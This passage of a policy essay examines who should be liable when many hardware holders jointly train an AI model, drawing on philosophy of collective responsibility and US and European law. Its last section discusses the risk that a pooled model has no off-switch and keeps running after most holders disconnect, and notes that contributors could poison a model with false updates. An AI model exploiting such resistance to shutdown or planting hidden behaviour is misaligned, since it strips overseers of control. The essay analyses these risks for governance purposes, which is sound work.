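None of this excuses people who help knowingly. In another of Feinberg's examples, a man who lends a gun for a bank robbery is guilty of the robbery, while an acquaintance who sees the robbers enter with suspicious bulges in their pockets and does nothing is legally innocent but deserves some blame. A holder who lends chips after learning that the coordinator skipped a required safety test is like the man who lends the gun. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* likewise bases accountability on whether a member intended to take part in a group effort, which would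 cover a small contributor who joined deliberately but not the owner of a hijacked machine.

### Strangers who could have organised

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that people who merely happen to be in the same place can be responsible as a group if any reasonable person would see what they should do together and that it would probably succeed. If the right action was unclear, she thought they might still be to blame for not organising themselves to decide what to do.

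*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) adapts Held's example of passengers in a subway car who watch a bully beat someone up. Any two of them could stop him together, but none could do it alone. Held would spread the responsibility over all the passengers, perhaps unequally. Schmid objects that one passenger may have called the police and begged the others for help while they looked away, and that this passenger has done nothing wrong even though the group has failed. Schmid would blame those who refused, provided that all the passengers were jointly aware of what was happening.

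In a pool with no organiser, a public warning could create this shared awareness. A holder who may not have known that the run was illegal can then see that everyone should stop or register, and can see the others discussing it. Someone who urges the pool to register, gets no answer and disconnects is like Schmid's passenger and should owe nothing.

Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). A group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. Voting alone may not meet this standard. Suppose three people govern a pool and agree to continue only if the model has passed its safety test and the state has granted a permit. Ana believes both are true, Ben believes only that the model passed, and Carla believes only that the permit was granted. They vote two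 to one that the model passed, two to one that the permit was granted, and two to one against continuing. To avoid contradicting itself, the group needs a procedure that can overrule some of these majorities. List and Pettit therefore treat such a group as an agent whose judgments can differ from those of its members.

Pluralis Research, as a company, could pass this test, but its contributors take no part in its decisions. A pool connected only by software would fail, because averaging parameters is arithmetic and involves no judgment. List and Pettit still allow people to hold a loose group responsible to push it into organising itself. Requiring a pool to name a responsible person would have a similar purpose.

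| View | One actor splits a run | Pool with a coordinator | Pool with no organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The actor is to blame, and cloud companies only for their own carelessness | Each person answers for their own part | Only holders who knew they were doing wrong |
| Feinberg | Ordinary individual fault | Members pay for others only with solidarity, notice and some control | Group liability is very hard to justify |
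| Held | Cloud companies unaware of each other's part are not to blame | Members too, if the wrong is obvious and they could stop it together | Members, once the right action is obvious |
| List and Pettit | The actor | The coordinating company, or the pool if its members really govern it | Nobody as a group until it can make decisions |

Other philosophers doubt that the dispute should depend on whether groups have minds. David Cooper (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, observes that people often blame a group when they could not name its members, so they cannot just be blaming a list of individuals. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, replies that such people may be mistaken. She agrees with Lewis that groups cannot form intentions, but she thinks this rules out only one idea of blame, which she traces to Kant. She would ask instead whether a group can produce harm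 and be blamed for it. A pool with no organiser can produce harm, so her approach could apply to it even though List and Pettit's could not.

### What the law forbids

The best-known ban on collective punishment comes from the laws of war. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an occupying army to impose a general penalty, "pecuniary or otherwise", on a population for the acts of individuals unless the population can be regarded as jointly responsible. The stricter Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids punishing protected persons, mainly civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power, for offences they did not personally commit. A 1977 protocol extended the ban to many civil wars. An occupier therefore could not fine a town because one resident had joined an illegal training run. The treaties do not stop a government at peace from fining the members of a compute pool, although the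 UN Human Rights Committee considers that even a national emergency cannot justify collective punishment.

In peacetime, criminal law gives the strongest protection against group liability. The US Supreme Court stated in *Scales v. United States* (1961) that guilt is personal. It upheld a Communist Party member's conviction only because he was an active member who knew of the party's illegal aims and intended to further them. This principle can leave a crime unpunished. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) quote a prosecutor on cases in which one of two parents has injured a baby, nobody can tell which, and prosecutors charge neither. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty with one unknown saboteur among 1,000 holders.

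Conspiracy is an important exception. Daniel Pinkerton was in prison when his brother Walter committed some of the tax offences they had planned, but in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Daniel's conviction for them. Prosecutors would have to prove that the holders had agreed to commit a crime. Joining a pool is not enough by itself.

American civil fines do not generally require personal guilt, so a legislature could fine a holder without requiring proof that he meant to do wrong. The Constitution can still protect members of a group. After a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, a state court held more than 100 people jointly liable for about $1.25 million in lost business. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). People who had used violence could owe compensation for the damage it did, but a person could be liable for membership alone only if the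 group had unlawful aims and he intended to further them. The decision rested on the right to protest, so a pool could rely on it only if a court also treated training a model as protected speech or association.

European courts give less weight to whether a penalty is labelled "civil". In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights treated a small traffic fine as criminal, although German law did not. In 1997 it ruled against Switzerland, which had fined a dead man's heirs for his tax evasion. A European government would therefore struggle to make innocent holders pay a punitive fine for someone else's breach.

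EU competition law shows how a group fine might meet this objection. If the Commission bases a trade association's fine on its members' turnover and the association cannot pay, the association must ask its members to contribute. If they do not, the Commission can collect from members whose representatives sat on the body that made the unlawful decision, and then from other members active in the affected market. A member is exempt if it did not carry out the decision and either did not know about it or had distanced itself before the investigation began. No member pays more than 10 percent of its annual turnover. These protections resemble Feinberg's conditions of notice and control, and they would excuse Schmid's helpful passenger. The AI Act has no similar rule for a consortium.

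Fair notice limits civil fines as well as criminal penalties. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing suggested that she knew she had to. Courts have read this case narrowly, but someone who merely owned eight chips when a registration law took effect could make a similar argument. That argument would be much weaker for someone who connected those chips to a pool after the law was widely publicised. The constitutional ban on retroactive punishment does not normally apply to American civil penalties, and courts have made companies pay under CERCLA for waste they dumped before Congress passed it in 1980.

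Penalties must also be proportionate. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in lawful but undeclared cash. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that taking all of it would be an excessive fine, since his failure to declare it had deprived the government only of information. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that the ban on excessive fines also binds the states. A holder in an unregistered run that harmed nobody could use Bajakajian's argument against a $100,000 surety payment, and even more easily against the $3 million bill that Segerson's tax could produce. Courts would probably uphold a $6,000 charge, about 2.4 percent of the cost of the holder's hardware.

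The excessive fines rule does not cap ordinary compensation between private parties. A court could constitutionally order one holder to pay for a $10 million loss even if it could not fine him that much.

### When the holders cannot pay

A lawful penalty has little effect on someone who cannot pay it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a coordinator has $4 million and its model has a 3 percent chance of causing a $100 million loss. A $100,000 safety test would reduce the chance to 2 percent. The test would cut society's expected loss by $1 million, but the coordinator's own expected loss by only $40,000 (1 percent of $4 million). If the coordinator must pay for accidents however careful it was, it will skip the test.

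Liability for negligence works better here. If a court would excuse a coordinator that had run the test, running it would remove an expected cost of $120,000 (3 percent of $4 million), which is more than the test costs. A coordinator with only $3 million would save just $90,000 by testing, less than the test costs, so it would still skip the test.

Much of the holders' combined $250 million of hardware may be out of a claimant's reach. A holder can put his eight chips into a company that owns nothing else, so a claimant gets at most a used server. If a bank financed the chips, it will often be paid first. Chips also lose value as they age, and the harm may come years after the run.

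Other holders own no hardware. At $3 per chip-hour, renting eight H100s for the imagined run would cost about $16,700. The renter could then owe $100,000 as a surety and have nothing worth seizing. Legislators could make the cloud company that owns the chips liable, but it may not have known what the customer was doing. By contrast, since 2005 US law has not held a car rental firm liable for a customer's crash merely because it owns the car, though the firm is still liable for its own negligence.

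Thieves can also contribute other people's machines, as criminals already do when they break into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. The owner of a hijacked machine never chose to join and should not pay. But a willing holder could also claim to have been hacked, so a court might ask whether he reported a break-in promptly and whose account received the rewards.

Requiring applicants to prove they have assets or insurance before they join would deal with many of these problems. But Shavell points out that such requirements can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm. In a compute pool, they might exclude students and small laboratories while admitting well-funded companies with riskier plans.

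Large joint liabilities would probably discourage universities too, because they have money and are easy to find. According to Hyperdimensional, most universities have at best a few hundred AI chips for all their researchers. Before losses from slow connections, five universities with 300 H100s each could together perform about 3.8×10^24 operations in 29 days, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. If each university were liable for the other four and for every later user of the model, its lawyers might refuse to let it take part. An exemption for small contributors would not help much in a pool of five, because each supplies 20 percent.

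### Would open pools reduce the risks of AI?

Supporters of decentralised training think governments should welcome these pools. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that they would make AI safer overall, though he works for Pluralis Research and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In his design, contributors earn part-ownership of a model that is split among their machines, and nobody can extract a complete copy. A malicious user therefore could not privately strip out its safeguards, as people can with models whose parameters are public. Everyone would know how the contributors trained it and on what data. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model, and companies would have less reason to race each other if cooperation produced the best results.

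Kryś and colleagues add that pools could train on private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, without its owners handing it over. They also think cheap, collectively owned models could limit the power of the largest companies.

Some of Long's claims go too far. He expects a public design to remove all risk of hidden, deliberately planted flaws, but he also warns that contributors might send false updates to change a model's behaviour. Rival pools might also race each other. His paper leaves the technical details of preventing extraction to later work, and Pluralis itself kept copies of every stage in its 2026 run.

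Long concedes that a model spread over a pool has no off-switch, which he considers the most serious long-term danger. A company can shut down its data centre, but a pooled model keeps running as long as enough machines stay connected. If it needs 100 of the pool's 1,000 machines, it can still run after the holders of 900 obey an order to disconnect. Holders who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who leave.

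Outsiders might stop a dangerous training run by joining it and deliberately sending bad updates. Long notes that this works only if the pool checks just some of the work. If the pool could easily verify all of it, governments might have to disrupt the communication network instead. Sending bad updates also wouldn't affect a model that had already finished training.

Critics can reply that authorities have more ways to control ordinary open models. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model at scale still takes specialised chips, usually in large data centres, where a government can intervene. A fully decentralised network would remove that option. Supporters can answer that anyone who downloads an open model can alter it, whereas changing Long's model would need the agreement of many participants. Both arguments are sound, and the choice between the two approaches depends on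 whether misuse by individuals or loss of control over the whole system is the greater danger.

Group liability would do little to restore the off-switch, because the last 100 holders are likely to be the ones no court can reach. It would be fairer to give each holder a personal duty to disconnect when ordered to. Even Lewis could accept this, since each holder would answer only for his own refusal. Long's payment scheme would strengthen the case for group liability, because contributors who own shares in a model, earn income from it and vote on its future come closer to meeting Feinberg's conditions of common fate and control.

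Sceptics think governments will fail to control AI development whatever liability rule they choose. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that raising compute thresholds as chips get cheaper would spare small developers but miss capable models, because developers learn to do more with less compute. In 2024 he noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion, on important tests 18 months after its release. Models can also improve by using more compute for each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Ball fears that attempts to control AI will resemble the war on drugs and push development out of sight.

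Another weakness, Ansari finds, is that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own reports of compute, with no independent technical way to check them. The training compute of leading models has also doubled about every six months.

Legislators can revise thresholds, as California's annual review allows, and can limit their use to deciding which runs deserve a closer look. Kryś and colleagues add that new training methods change where developers can use compute but do not reduce how much they need. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any method that works for pools. If pools fall far enough behind and defences against misuse improve, governments may not need to intervene.

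Ball's objections apply mainly to penalties for crossing a compute threshold. Someone who sues over a $10 million loss does not have to prove that the model used 10^25 operations, so people could still sue for compensation even if every threshold became obsolete. His warning about secrecy also applies to compensation, because pools may stop keeping the contributor lists that make their members easy to sue.
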